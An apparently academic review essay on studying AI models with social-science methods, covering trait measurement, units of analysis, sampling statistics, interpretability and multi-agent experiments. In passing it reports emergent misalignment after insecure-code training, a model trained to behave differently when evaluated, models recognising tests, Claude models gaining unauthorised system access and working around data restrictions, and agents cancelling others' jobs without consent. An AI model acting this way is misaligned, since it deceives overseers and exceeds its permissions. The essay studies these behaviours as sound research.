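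Contreras then collected 2,500 ordinary answers from the same models and had 151 people rate a sample of them. The models' descriptions of themselves had an average correlation of 0.09 with these ratings. The highest correlation was 0.40, for verbosity, but with so few models even that could be chance. Llama 4 Maverick described itself as slightly less guarded than the average model, while the raters found it much more guarded. These traits came from the behaviour of models, so human vocabulary can't explain the poor match, which seems to come from asking models to describe themselves. On responsiveness, the models' self-descriptions agreed better with ratings by other AI models (0.53) than with ratings by people (0.18), so a researcher who used only AI raters could have concluded that the questionnaire worked.

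Zhao, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents*, didn't ask the models anything. They derived traits from records of AI agents at work:

1. They gathered 345,667 published records and drew a balanced sample of 27,803, covering 80 models and 12 kinds of task, such as programming and research.
2. They had a language model label what the agent was doing at each step, for example planning or analysing, and used a standard program to count types of words. This gave 318 features.
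3. They subtracted the effects of the task and of the harness, which is the software that connects a model to its tools.
4. They kept a feature only if a model showed it steadily within a task and models differed in it in similar ways across tasks. Only 79 features passed.
5. They ran a factor analysis on these features and found six factors.

| Trait | What a high scorer does | Models with high scores |
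|---|---|---|
| Planful | States its next step almost every time | Claude Sonnet 4.6, Kimi K3 |
| Deliberate | Analyses each result before it acts | Kimi K2.7 Code, Llama 3.1 70B |
| Talkative | Writes full sentences instead of terse notes | GPT-4o, the Llama 3 models |
| Responsible | Uses words like "we", "please" and "thanks" | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o |
| Energetic | Narrates its own checking, with words like "Great" | DeepSeek V3.2 Exp, MiniMax M2.1 |
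| Absolutist | Uses words like "never" and "always" | Gemini 3 Pro, DeepSeek V3.2 |

The models' own Big Five answers barely predicted these traits. Extraversion, for instance, had a correlation of 0.07 with the energetic factor. The absolutist factor was the least stable when the team repeated the analysis, leaving out one kind of task each time.

The names in this list need the same caution as the names of human traits. Calling a model "responsible" here describes only how it addresses the reader, though somebody who hears the word will expect the model to be careful with their files. Four of the six traits concern writing style. Planfulness looks more substantial, because planful models also succeeded more often at their tasks (a correlation of 0.38). But planning may not be the reason, since newer models are both more planful and better at most things.

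Other methods find other traits. *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (2026) reports three factors that it matched across three models, one of which combines narcissism, a taste for risk and a tendency to claim to be superintelligent. No human personality test includes anything like that last tendency, so a researcher who started with the Big Five would not have looked for it.

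Questionnaires have mostly failed to predict how models behave. Traits derived from behaviour at least start from what models do, but they still have to predict behaviour that wasn't used to derive them. As a demanding test, a developer could train a model to plan more when it writes code, then check whether it also plans more when it does research or answers customers. If it does, planfulness is probably a trait of the model and not just a habit specific to coding.

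## What counts as one AI subject, and what data does a study need?

Anyone who calls planfulness a trait of a model has already decided what counts as one model. Researchers who study people rarely face that decision, because a person has one body and one continuous memory. A chatbot can hold thousands of conversations at once, under different instructions for different customers, and its maker may later change it but keep the name.

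Suppose a study reports that a chatbot gives cautious medical advice. The researcher could have counted any of five things as one case (the unit of analysis), and each choice supports a different conclusion.

| Unit | One case | What "cautious" then describes | What could mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained weights (the internal numbers) | One fixed network | Whatever runs on that network, over the instructions tried | Other instructions may produce a reckless adviser |
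| Persona | One character, such as the default assistant | That character, wherever it appears | The model may slip out of character |
| Conversation | One exchange, from first message to last | How caution grows or fades as the exchange goes on | The user's own messages shape the replies |
| Deployed product | The chatbot as users meet it on a given date | The advice users get | Hidden instructions or filters may be the cause |
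| Family | All the models from one developer or one base model | The effect of shared data and training methods | A single member may differ from the rest |

Studies often collect data on one of these units and draw conclusions about another. For example, a figure for the small Llama model's generosity in the dictator game applies to one of its personas rather than to the network.

Anthropic's *Claude's values across models and languages* (2026) treats products and model families as its subjects. It uses 300,000 real conversations to compare the values that different Claude models express in different languages. To make the comparison, it reduces thousands of values to four scales, one of which runs from emotional warmth to rigour. Data like these describe what users receive better than a laboratory test could. They are weaker evidence of what causes the differences, because people who write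 in different languages may also ask about different things.

### What a user is talking to

Philosophers reached the same problem by asking what a chatbot's user is talking to. David Chalmers argues in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* that it is a virtual entity tied to the memory of one conversation. This entity needn't have a mind, but it has what he calls quasi-beliefs, which means that one can interpret its behaviour as if it believed things. *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* (Congdon 2025) quotes passages in which Chalmers admits that quasi-beliefs are easy to have, since a robot vacuum cleaner with a map has them too. Quasi-beliefs closely resemble the as-if objectives that economists infer from choices.

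Chalmers wants a candidate that does the actual processing, persists through the conversation and behaves coherently. He arrives at his answer by elimination, in steps that Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, set out:

1. The weights don't change during a conversation, and the same weights behave very differently from one conversation to another.
2. The hardware doesn't match the conversation either. One reply may come from a machine in New York and the next from a machine in Texas, and each machine serves many users at once.
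3. A better candidate is the model as it runs in one conversation, on whatever hardware. Philosophers call this a virtual instance. But some products switch to a different model partway through, for example to handle a hard question, and that would replace one virtual instance with another.
4. Chalmers therefore settles on the thread, a series of instances in which each takes over the conversation so far from the one before.

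Beckmann and Butlin would stop at the third step, because a switch between models destroys the intermediate results that the first model has stored for every earlier token. A model draws on these results to produce each new token. In Llama 3 70B, which is far smaller than the leading models, the 101st token draws on 64,000 streams of them (8 in each of 80 layers, for each of 100 earlier tokens). Some of these results work like intentions. When Claude had to write a line that rhymed with "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", researchers found that a pattern standing for "rabbit" became active before the line began and then steered the wording towards that ending. If a product switched models after the words "His hunger", the new model would receive the text without the plan, and might end the line with "habit".

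Social scientists should choose between threads and virtual instances according to what they are studying. If they want to know how months of chatting affect a lonely user, they should count threads, because the user experiences one companion. To explain the AI's replies, they should count virtual instances by dividing the record wherever the model changed, which they can do only if the company discloses those points.

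The philosopher Jonathan Birch thinks that even positing a virtual instance goes too far, and that the persisting partner is an illusion. In his view, only the transcript and the similarity of the weights connect one step of the conversation to the next. The 64,000 streams are a fair but incomplete reply to him, because a server can discard the stored results and rebuild nearly identical ones by running the same model over the transcript. Whatever this implies about minds, it helps researchers, because anyone with the weights and the complete transcript can reconstruct a case at any point and continue it from there.

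### The character and the network that plays it

A single thread can contain more than one character. Congdon objects that if a user tells a chatbot to act as a villain, its quasi-beliefs invert at once, even though the thread stays the same. For questions about values or personality, the character may be a better unit of study than the thread.

Murray Shanahan, who describes chatbots as engaged in role play, complicates this by suggesting in *Simulacra as Conscious Exotica* that a model plays a whole distribution of characters at once instead of a single fixed one. For example, a user might ask a chatbot to think of an animal, ask several questions about it and then ask for the answer. The chatbot may say "otter", then say "beaver" when the user goes back one step and asks again, and both may fit everything it said earlier. On this account, a conversation is one of many possible paths, and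 a researcher has to continue it repeatedly from the same point to learn what the others look like. The rabbit is a counterexample, because the network had prepared a particular word in advance. Researchers can measure how much is still undecided at a given moment.

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), who work at Anthropic, propose in *The Persona Selection Model* that a network learns to simulate many characters from the text it is first trained on, and that the developer's later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. They think we can sensibly discuss what the Assistant wants without attributing the same wishes to the network, just as we can discuss what a character in a novel wants without attributing those wishes to the novelist.

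This account makes sense of some odd behaviour. A Claude model running a vending machine business told a customer it would deliver products in person, wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie. No developer would have trained it to say that, but a character put together from human writing might say it. In another experiment, researchers trained a model on many paraphrases of the statement that an AI assistant called Pangolin responds in German. They never showed it a German reply, but it answered in German when they told it to respond as Pangolin.

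Other behaviour fits the theory less well. When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 worked out that it was correct, answered that it was incorrect, then apologised and reversed its answer. Marks and colleagues attribute this to the network failing to portray the character well, like an actor given contradictory stage directions. That could be right, but the theory becomes hard to refute if researchers attribute humanlike answers to the character and all others to the network's poor portrayal of it. They would need to say beforehand which failures count against the theory.

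Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of the system's behavior the Assistant explains. At one extreme, the network has its own aims and the Assistant is a mask. At the other, the network has no aims of its own and only computes what the Assistant would do. If the second view is right, the Assistant is a sufficient unit of study for most social science. If the first is even partly right, a researcher could describe the Assistant perfectly and still fail to predict what the system does.

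Researchers can already locate personas inside a network. For *The Assistant Axis* (2026), Lu and colleagues had three open-weight models play 275 roles, such as analyst, ghost and bohemian, and averaged each model's internal activity for each role. They looked for the directions along which the roles differed most. In Gemma, 4 directions accounted for 70% of the variation, compared with 8 in Qwen and 19 in Llama. In all three models, the main direction ran from roles like teacher and librarian to roles like ghost and demon, and the default assistant was near the librarian end.

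Lu and colleagues also found that models can drift away from the assistant's end of this axis, for instance during emotional conversations. A researcher who interviews a chatbot at length therefore can't assume she is still interviewing the same character at the end. With an open-weight model, she could measure its position on the axis at every turn and exclude the turns where it drifted, or study them separately.

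### Insecure code and unrelated questions

Striking evidence that one system can hold several behavioural profiles came from an accidental discovery. Jan Betley was training a model on insecure code for a different experiment when he asked it about its own alignment, and it described itself as misaligned. Betley and colleagues then further trained GPT-4o on 6,000 pieces of code with security holes. When they asked the new model questions unrelated to code, some of its answers were hostile to humanity, recommended violence or gave deceptive advice. A control model trained on secure code gave no such answers. Researchers call the effect emergent misalignment.

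Beckmann and Butlin argue that the model must have been able to give its answers about medicine and politics before the further training, because examples of code can't have taught it what to say on those subjects. This is their reply to the objection that the training just made a worse model, so the experiment compares two systems with one profile each. In a similar experiment, a model that had learned to answer a coding question with a command for deleting files later named Hitler as the dinner guest it would invite.

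Evidence from inside the network supports them. Wang and colleagues compared GPT-4o before and after such training and found a feature that had become more active. The same feature responds to quotations from morally dubious characters in ordinary text. When they strengthened it, the model misbehaved more, and when they weakened it, the model misbehaved less. So the training seems largely to have strengthened something the original model had already learned from text.

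A model trained on the same code does not become broadly misaligned if the user's message explicitly asks for insecure code. Marks and colleagues explain that someone who slips a security hole into a stranger's program is probably malicious, while someone who writes one on request is only being helpful.

*AI Behavioral Science* argues that an as-if objective a researcher infers from a model's choices may belong to only one of the model's several modes, so she also has to find out which situations bring out each mode. People also behave differently at work and at home, but experimenters have a fair idea of what makes them switch, whereas the connection in models between careless programming and admiration for dictators was unexpected.

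### A thousand answers from ten models

Models answer quickly and cheaply, so a study can collect thousands of answers. How much evidence they provide depends on what the study counts as one subject. Suppose ten models each answer a yes-or-no question 100 times, and two answers from the same model correlate at 0.5. Half of the variation in the answers then comes from differences between models and half from chance within each model.

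Statisticians use the design effect to work out how much information such a sample contains. One way to find it is to take any single answer and add up its correlations with all the answers in the sample. Its correlation with itself is 1, with the 99 others from the same model 0.5 each, and with the 900 from other models 0 if the models are independent. In general, with *m* answers per model and a correlation of ρ,

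design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1) × ρ = 1 + 99 × 0.5 = 50.5

If every answer were independent, the sum would be 1. Here it is 50.5, so the average of the 1,000 answers is only as precise as the average of about 20 independent ones (1,000 / 50.5). If half the answers are "yes", a researcher who ignores the correlation will report a margin of error of about 3 percentage points, when the correct figure is about 22.

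| Models | Answers from each | Total answers | Design effect | Equivalent independent answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 100 | 5.5 | 18 |
| 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 50.5 | 20 |
| 10 | 10,000 | 100,000 | 5,000.5 | 20 |
| 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 5.5 | 182 |

Adding more models helps a great deal, but asking the same ten more often is almost useless here, because the total for ten models can never exceed 10 / 0.5 = 20.

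But many models are built from the same few base models, the networks that developers have trained only to predict text, so the models aren't independent either. Suppose that five of the ten models come from one base model and five from another, and that answers from different models with the same base correlate at 0.3. Each answer then also has a correlation of 0.3 with the 400 answers from the four other models with the same base. The design effect rises to 50.5 + 400 × 0.3 = 170.5, so the 1,000 answers give about as much information as 6 independent ones.

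Adding models therefore helps less than it appears to. Sühr and colleagues mention a public leaderboard with more than 4,500 models, but Ilić and Gignac had to discard most entries on such a leaderboard as redundant. Researchers should at least report which models share a base model and check whether their result holds when they leave out one model family at a time.

This calculation applies to conclusions about models in general. If the question is only how one model responds to one prompt, 100 answers from separate conversations count as 100 observations. They are still weak evidence about other prompts, because they all share whatever is peculiar to that wording. Contreras's 30 answers per item, for example, are plenty of data on each of the 25 models, but the sample is at most 25 for testing whether models that describe themselves as guarded also behave that way.

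### Models that change or disappear

A psychologist can repeat an experiment from 2019 by recruiting new people and expecting them to resemble the original participants. A researcher may be unable to do the same with a commercial chatbot, because the provider can update the model between tests or retire it. *AI Behavioral Science* describes findings about such models as observations of a changing system at a particular date.

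According to RLHF Book's *An Introduction to Character Training* (2026), AI companies make small changes to a model's personality over time to improve users' experience, and public benchmarks often don't reveal them. These changes can affect what a social scientist wants to measure. For example, a model could become warmer or more inclined to flatter while its mathematics score stayed the same.

*AI Behavioral Science* lists four remedies:

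1. **Record exactly what was tested.** Researchers should ask for a specific dated version where the provider offers one, and publish the version, the dates and the complete prompts. This doesn't reveal instructions that the provider has hidden, and it can't bring back a retired model.
2. **Repeat a fixed set of tests.** Suppose a model gives its token away in 62 of 100 draws in March and in 41 of 100 in June. Chance alone would produce a gap that large well under 1% of the time, so something has probably changed. If the researchers publish the tests, however, a later model may have read them, so it is safer to keep some of them private.
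3. **Take a behavioural fingerprint.** This is a set of prompts whose answers differ reliably between systems, whether or not they have any scientific interest. If the pattern of answers shifts, there is probably a different system behind the same name. A fingerprint can show that a model has changed but not whether the change matters to a given study.
4. **Repeat the study on an open-weight model.** Anyone can keep a copy, so the result will remain open to checking. It may not hold for the commercial model that people actually use.

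The first remedy takes almost no effort, so there is little excuse for omitting it. The second and third require years of repeated testing, which seldom fits within a single research grant. That is presumably why *AI Behavioral Science* calls for shared infrastructure. Once a model is withdrawn, outsiders have only its transcripts and can no longer ask it new questions.

### Experiments that nobody could run on people

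Despite these difficulties, AI systems allow experiments that are impossible or unethical with human beings. A researcher can copy a conversation at its tenth turn, change one sentence in half of the copies, and continue each copy many times. The two groups then start out identical except for that sentence, whereas randomly assigned groups of human volunteers resemble each other only on average. Since the model can start afresh each time, no trial affects the next.

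She can also change what a subject learns early in training. Tice and colleagues added extra descriptions of AI behaving badly to one model's early training text and of AI behaving well to another's. After later training, the first assistant behaved worse and the second better. The researchers could test the effect of different reading directly, while a historian can only speculate about how a generation would have turned out if it had read different books.

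Hua and colleagues trained a model on documents stating that it adds a certain kind of label to its code only when someone is evaluating it. The model then began to add the labels when its prompt stated or implied that it was under evaluation. Test awareness is hard to study because researchers rarely know whether a model has it. They know that this model does, so they could use such a model to check whether a proposed method for detecting test awareness works.

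Training a large model from scratch is far too expensive for most universities, so most of these experiments use small models or add a little training to a finished model, as Betley and colleagues did. It is uncertain how well conclusions from small models apply to large ones.

### When internal evidence changes the reading of behaviour

Researchers can also look at what happens inside a model while it answers. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that uses two copies of the model under study. The first copy receives a snapshot of the model's internal activity, a long list of numbers, and describes it in words. The second tries to reconstruct the numbers from the description alone. The researchers train the two copies together to make the reconstruction as accurate as possible,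 so the description has to carry information about the original activity.

Anthropic used the method to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. In some tests, the descriptions indicated that the model was treating the situation as an evaluation, although it hadn't written this anywhere. Someone with only the transcript would take good conduct in such a test as a sign of how the model behaves in ordinary use, but given the internal evidence, it may show only how the model behaves when tested.

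The descriptions could still be wrong. A language model writes them, and its training rewards them for being useful to the second copy, not directly for being true or even readable. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their cases with other methods, such as varying the prompt. An earlier method traces a computation step by step, but Anthropic acknowledged that it captured only a fraction of what happened in the network and took a few hours of human work even for a prompt of a few dozen words.

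The need for such evidence is growing. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning less revealing than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Behavioural scientists who rely on what models write will therefore miss more of the process that produced it.

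Researchers who use internal evidence still have to choose a unit. Beckmann and Butlin describe work by Gilg and colleagues, who found a direction in a network's activity that tracks how much the model favours a task. For the default assistant, activity along this direction is high for creative writing and low for writing a phishing email, a message meant to trick people into giving away passwords. For an evil persona on the same network, it is high for the phishing email. At least by this measure, a researcher looking for the model's own preferences would find only those of the current character.

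### What outside researchers can get

In 2026, what a university researcher can learn about a model depends mostly on how its developer released it.

| | Commercial model | Open-weight model | Model with open training data, such as OLMo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask it questions | Yes, until the company retires it | Yes | Yes |
| Train it further | Only if the company offers this | Yes | Yes |
| Inspect internal activity | No | Yes | Yes |
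| Search its training text | No | Rarely | Yes |
| Read real users' conversations | Only what the company publishes | No central record exists | No central record exists |

The most widely used systems are mostly in the first column, and researchers usually reach them through an interface that hides much of the system. According to RLHF Book, character training, the part of development that most directly shapes a persona, was still largely absent from the public literature in mid-2026. A social scientist trying to explain a chatbot's manner may therefore be unable to find out how its makers produced it.

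Companies do publish some of what they see. Anthropic issues a report on each new model and a risk report every three to six months, and has begun to publish separate reports on particular kinds of behaviour. One of these, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), covers cases in which Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website or worked around a restriction on data. Anthropic left out the names of the organisations involved and other details, at the organisations' request and to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. These are good reasons, but readers can't check how the company chose its cases or what else was in the records.

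Some outsiders get closer access by invitation. After Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) announced plans for an independent review with METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Such a review can answer questions about a particular incident. It is less useful to a sociologist studying how a chatbot talks to teenagers, a question that may not interest the company.

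*AI Behavioral Science* asks for comparatively little. Researchers can adopt its reporting standards on their own, but the repeated testing it recommends would work much better if companies kept old versions of their systems available and announced every change, which only they can do.

Research on emergent misalignment shows how access determines which studies researchers can do. Betley and colleagues didn't work at OpenAI, but they could discover the effect in GPT-4o because OpenAI let its customers train the model further. They couldn't examine the model's internal workings. Researchers at OpenAI found the feature responsible for the effect in GPT-4o, while outsiders had to look for similar features in open-weight models.

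## Do groups of AI agents need a sociology of their own?

A researcher could predict exactly how a single AI agent will answer and still be wrong about what a thousand of them will do together. Émile Durkheim, a founder of sociology, thought the same about people. He argued that sociology should study social facts, the collective patterns that exist outside any individual and constrain what individuals do. The French language is an example, because nobody alive invented it, yet a child born in Paris has to learn its rules to be understood.

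Bülbül (2026), in *From the Physics of Society to a Sociology of Artificial Agents*, suggests looking for "artificial social facts". These are collective patterns that arise from repeated interactions among artificial agents, can't be reduced to the behaviour of any one agent, and can shape what other agents do. Bülbül doesn't claim that agents form societies or have experiences. *Generative AI collective behavior needs an interactionist paradigm* (2026), which names Woolgar as one of its forerunners, also calls for a distinct sociology of machines built on human sociology.

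Lee, Bu and colleagues (2026) set a stricter standard in *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies*. They would call a group of agents a society only if its members pursue their own objectives, operate under shared rules, make their own decisions, and interact in large numbers over a long time. They say no existing system meets all four conditions. The agents that solved the Navier–Stokes problem would presumably fail the first, because they all worked towards one goal. Bülbül's definition is easier to use in an experiment, since a researcher can look for a pattern without deciding whether the group is a society.

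### The naming game

The experiment that Bülbül relies on comes from Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, which *Science Advances* published in 2025. They adapted a game that researchers had already used to study how people agree on a name for something:

1. The researchers create 24 agents from the same model and pick ten letters that can serve as names.
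2. A program draws two agents at random. Each receives the rules, the letters in random order, and a record of its last five encounters, which is empty at the start.
3. Each agent chooses a letter without seeing the other's choice.
4. If the letters match, both agents gain 100 points. If not, both lose 50.
5. The program adds the result to both records and draws another pair.

The prompt describes a game between two players. It doesn't mention a larger group, and nothing rewards the agents for agreeing across the whole group.

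The researchers ran the game with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and three generations of Meta's Llama. At first the agents rarely matched, but then they all settled on the same letter. This took no more than 15 rounds of play across the population for every model except Llama 2, the oldest. Groups of 200 agents also reached agreement, as did groups that could choose from the whole alphabet.

Some of the ten letters won far more often than others, although each should have won about equally often if they were interchangeable. Sometimes this was because individual agents already preferred a letter. Groups choosing from the whole alphabet, for example, always settled on A, which individual agents already favoured. But a group could favour one letter even when its members had no initial preference.

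To find out why, the researchers reduced the choice to Q and M. Llama 3.1 agents with no history chose M 50.8% of the time, which is consistent with chance. After one encounter, they nearly always kept a letter that had matched and switched if it had not, so the two letters remained equally common. A difference appeared in the third encounter, among agents that had failed twice. Those that had played Q and then M returned to Q 45% of the time, while those that had played M and then Q returned to M 85% of the time. Agents therefore began to use M more often, which made M more likely to match and led agents to use it even more.

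This doesn't fit Bülbül's definition neatly. The researchers traced the bias by giving different histories to single agents, so anyone who knew which histories to try could have predicted it from one agent. But researchers usually test a model for bias by looking at each agent's first choice, which would have missed it. Which letter wins in a particular run also depends on which agents happen to meet.

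The agreed letter did constrain the agents. Once a group had settled on a letter, the researchers added agents that always played the other one, and measured how many it took to convert everyone else. In similar experiments with people, the threshold was about 25% of the group. Among the models, it ranged from 2% for Llama 3 (about one agent in a group of 48) to 67% for Llama 2. A letter that the group tended to favour was harder to replace. Llama 3.1 groups that started out agreed on the less favoured letter abandoned it even when no such agents were added.

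### Whether the agents already knew the game

Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, object that the simulation's code makes agents keep only the last word they matched on, so their repeating it is trivial. They also suspect that the models' training data described such games and that the models were reproducing the expected result. They gave 14 models the rules ten times each and asked what the game resembled. Most identified a coordination game and answered that the best move after a match is to repeat it. Many also predicted that the players would converge.

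In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025), Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli answer that repeating a successful letter helps two partners but can prevent a group from agreeing, because different pairs will have settled on different letters. They also asked several models whether they were playing against one opponent or a whole population, and the answer was always one opponent. An agent could not infer from knowing the game that M should beat Q, and that knowledge would not explain why a committed minority can overturn an agreement.

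I think the reply succeeds on the bias and the tipping points, which no textbook account of the game would supply. It is less complete on convergence, because a model could have learned from its training data to try whatever its last partner played. But that possibility matters mainly to research that uses models as stand-ins for people. Barrie and Törnberg note that studying economics makes students more likely to reach the textbook outcome. Training on text about conventions may similarly lead agents to form them, but someone who wants to know what agents will do still learns something from seeing them do it.

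### Diffusion of responsibility in teams

Durkheim's concept is broad enough to fit many things, so a narrower idea from the study of people is a harder test. It has to explain what agents do and suggest how to change it. In 1968, the psychologists John Darley and Bibb Latané showed that people are less likely to act in an emergency when they believe others are present, and attributed this to diffusion of responsibility. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) looked for the same effect in teams of Claude agents.

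In their main task, the agents wrote a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and a missed case was fatal. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost per patient to $1,000 or less. It could not do both, because 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis. Meeting the 95% target meant treating at least 27 of them, and even if nobody else was treated, the average cost would be (27 × 4,000 + 73 × 500) / 100 = $1,445. The researchers wanted to see which goal the agents would sacrifice.

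Researchers compared one agent working alone with a team of a project manager and eight programmers, each responsible for one part. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the share of cases caught by the team's program was 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points with Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6, and 5 points or less with the two weaker models. In another task, recommending news without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the others had gaps of 12 to 17. Results from a model working alone, or from a team on one task, are therefore weak evidence of how a team will do on another task.

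To look for diffusion of responsibility, the researchers had another Claude model read the transcripts and record whether any agent tested the finished program, whether any noticed that it would harm patients, and whether any tried to fix it. Teams did these things less often. If that explains the gap, the gap should shrink between runs that match on all three. The table shows how much each arrangement improved on the ordinary team, with results pooled across the models.

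| Srinivasan and colleagues: sepsis task | More cases caught than by the ordinary team | After allowing for testing, noticing and fixing |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24 points | 4 points |
| Team with a group chat | 13 points | 3 points |
| Team with a safety lead | 26 points | 6 points |
| Team with a safety document | 15 points | 14 points |
| Team with both lead and document | 32 points | 12 points |

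The three behaviours account for 84% of the single agent's advantage. A safety lead, one programmer with authority to change anyone's work, restored most of these behaviours. The safety document, which the manager wrote before dividing up the job, didn't restore most of them but seems to have helped by making each programmer more cautious. Only the combination of lead and document brought every model's team close to the single agent. Neither the group chat nor having agents review one another's work helped reliably, though the chat helped some models.

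Each programmer had been given only one part of the program, but obeying narrow instructions does not fully explain the gap on the sepsis task. Srinivasan and colleagues agree that staying within an assigned task can be sensible. However, the gap did not close when they told every programmer that it was personally responsible for the safety of the whole system. Apparently, no programmer in particular took responsibility when all of them had it, which is much closer to what Darley and Latané found. The concept seems to transfer, at least for this task. In the news task, the three behaviours consistently explained part of the gap only for Opus 4.7, and the study tested no models from other companies.

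### When every user has an agent

The programmers in those teams worked towards the same goals, but *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) gave each agent a different person to serve and made all the agents share something scarce. Its 77 scenarios covered four settings. In one, between 4 and 16 researchers shared a budget for running AI jobs overnight. In the others, programmers competed to get their work into a software release, urgent patients needed appointments at a fully booked clinic, and friends placed a group order or booking. In each scenario, the team attempted the same task as a single agent, the coordinator, which acted for everybody.

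| Paliskara and colleagues: Claude Opus 5 | One agent for everybody | One agent per person, with messages |
|---|---|---|
| Computing budget (share of best possible value) | 64% | 30% |
| Software release (share of best possible value) | 92% | 81% |
| Clinic (urgent patient seen, displaced patient rebooked) | 84% | 71% |

With group orders and bookings, the coordinator honoured one person's special request about twice as often as the teams did.

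Some behaviour in groups of AI agents resembles that of large human committees. As teams sharing a computing budget grew from 4 agents to 16, the share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66% to 10%. Other behaviour varied by model, which a general theory of groups would not predict. GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank others' jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run, while Opus 5 agents never did.

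Letting agents talk to one another could even make them less successful. At the clinic, Opus 5 agents succeeded 70% of the time when they could message one another and 81% of the time when they could not.

Putting one agent in charge, the standard advice from organisational research, worked for the computing budget but not for group orders. When only a lead agent could place the order, 47% of Opus 5's failed runs succeeded, barely more than the 46% that succeeded when the researchers reran them without changes. The runs failed because agents placed orders before reading their messages. In at least 94% of cases, the agent that placed the order had been sent the request, but often hadn't seen it yet. When the software blocked the order until the agent had read all its messages, 73% of the failed runs succeeded. People leave messages unread too, but this fix came from knowing how the software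 delivers messages rather than how committees work.

### Moltbook

In these experiments, researchers chose the agents' tasks and partners. Moltbook, a forum like Reddit that opened to AI agents in January 2026, seemed to show what agents would do without that direction. Within days, the agents appeared to have founded a religion called Crustafarianism, debated their own consciousness and declared humanity obsolete.

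In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Li (2026) tried to work out how much of this came from people. The software behind most of the agents wakes them on a schedule, typically every four hours or more, but a person can tell an agent to post at any time. Li measured how regular each account's posts were by dividing the standard deviation of the gaps between posts by their average. Gaps of 4, 4, 5 and 3 hours give a ratio of 0.18, while gaps of 1, 1, 1 and 13 hours have the same average but give 1.3. Li counted accounts below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1 as under human influence.

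Of the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15% were autonomous by this measure, 55% were under human influence and 30% were unclear. None of the six viral phenomena Li examined began with a clearly autonomous account. A security breach then shut the forum for 44 hours, and people had to reconnect their agents by hand. In the first six hours after it reopened, 88% of the accounts that posted were irregular, as one would expect if their owners were paying close attention.

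The 15% is probably too low. An agent that wakes on schedule but decides at random whether to post will also leave irregular gaps. If it posts a fraction *p* of the times it wakes, its score will be about √(1 − *p*), which is 0.71 for an agent that posts half the time. Li would class that agent as unclear even if nobody had interfered with it. Scores from this formula can't exceed 1, so random skipping is a poor explanation for the 55%.

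Even an agent that behaves with perfect regularity may be following instructions a person wrote. *When Agents Talk* (2026) points out that people write the files that set a Moltbook agent's beliefs, personality and posting rules. *Let There Be Claws* (2026) concludes that nobody can separate human prompting from the agents' own choices using public posts alone.

The agents also interacted surprisingly little. Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026), in *Form Without Function*, analysed 1.3 million posts and found that only 3.3% of interactions were reciprocated, compared with 22% to 60% on human platforms. About 65% of comments had no argumentative connection to the post they answered. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) leaves open whether such results mean that the forum is a thin imitation of human social life or that agents are social in some unfamiliar way. So far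 little supports the second reading, because a lack of human-like conversation does not by itself show a new kind of social behaviour.

*The Hermon Moment* (Grinbaum, 2026) describes a better candidate for an artificial social fact, from outside the laboratory. In this case, about 1,200 agents that were meant to work separately developed conventions on a shared message board and then cited them as reasons for acting.

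### Studying people and machines together

Moltbook supports the view that a sociology of agents alone would study the wrong thing. In "A new sociology of humans and machines" (2024), Tsvetkova, Yasseri and colleagues argued that when people and machines depend on one another, the outcome can't be derived from the behaviour of either alone. In her later essay, Tsvetkova recommends systematically comparing mixed communities with all-human and all-machine ones. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026) takes up the same programme.

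"Machine culture" (Brinkmann and colleagues, 2023) makes a related argument about culture. As Bülbül summarises it, machines now affect how cultural traits vary, how they spread and which survive. Suppose people publish chatbots' rhyming poems, readers come to expect rhyme, and developers train the next models on the resulting poetry. A study of only the poets or only the models would miss part of why rhyme spread.

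*Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) reports almost exactly the comparison that Tsvetkova asks for. Every player chose between two identical roads each day. The trip took 20 minutes plus 80 minutes multiplied by the share of players on the chosen road, so an even split gave everyone a 60-minute trip. A daily message named the road that was emptier the day before and warned that many drivers might switch to it.

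| Ezaki and colleagues: groups of 20 | People's average journey | Agents' average journey |
|---|---|---|
| 20 people | 62 minutes | – |
| 15 people, 5 agents | 61 minutes | 61 minutes |
| 10 people, 10 agents | 57 minutes | 67 minutes |
| 5 people, 15 agents | 44 minutes | 80 minutes |
| 20 agents | – | 96 minutes |

Nearly all the agents, which ran on a small GPT-5.4 model, avoided the road they expected the others to take, so they crowded onto the other road and stayed there. When a group of 50 split 47 to 3, any agent on the busy road could have cut its journey from 95 minutes to 26 by switching.

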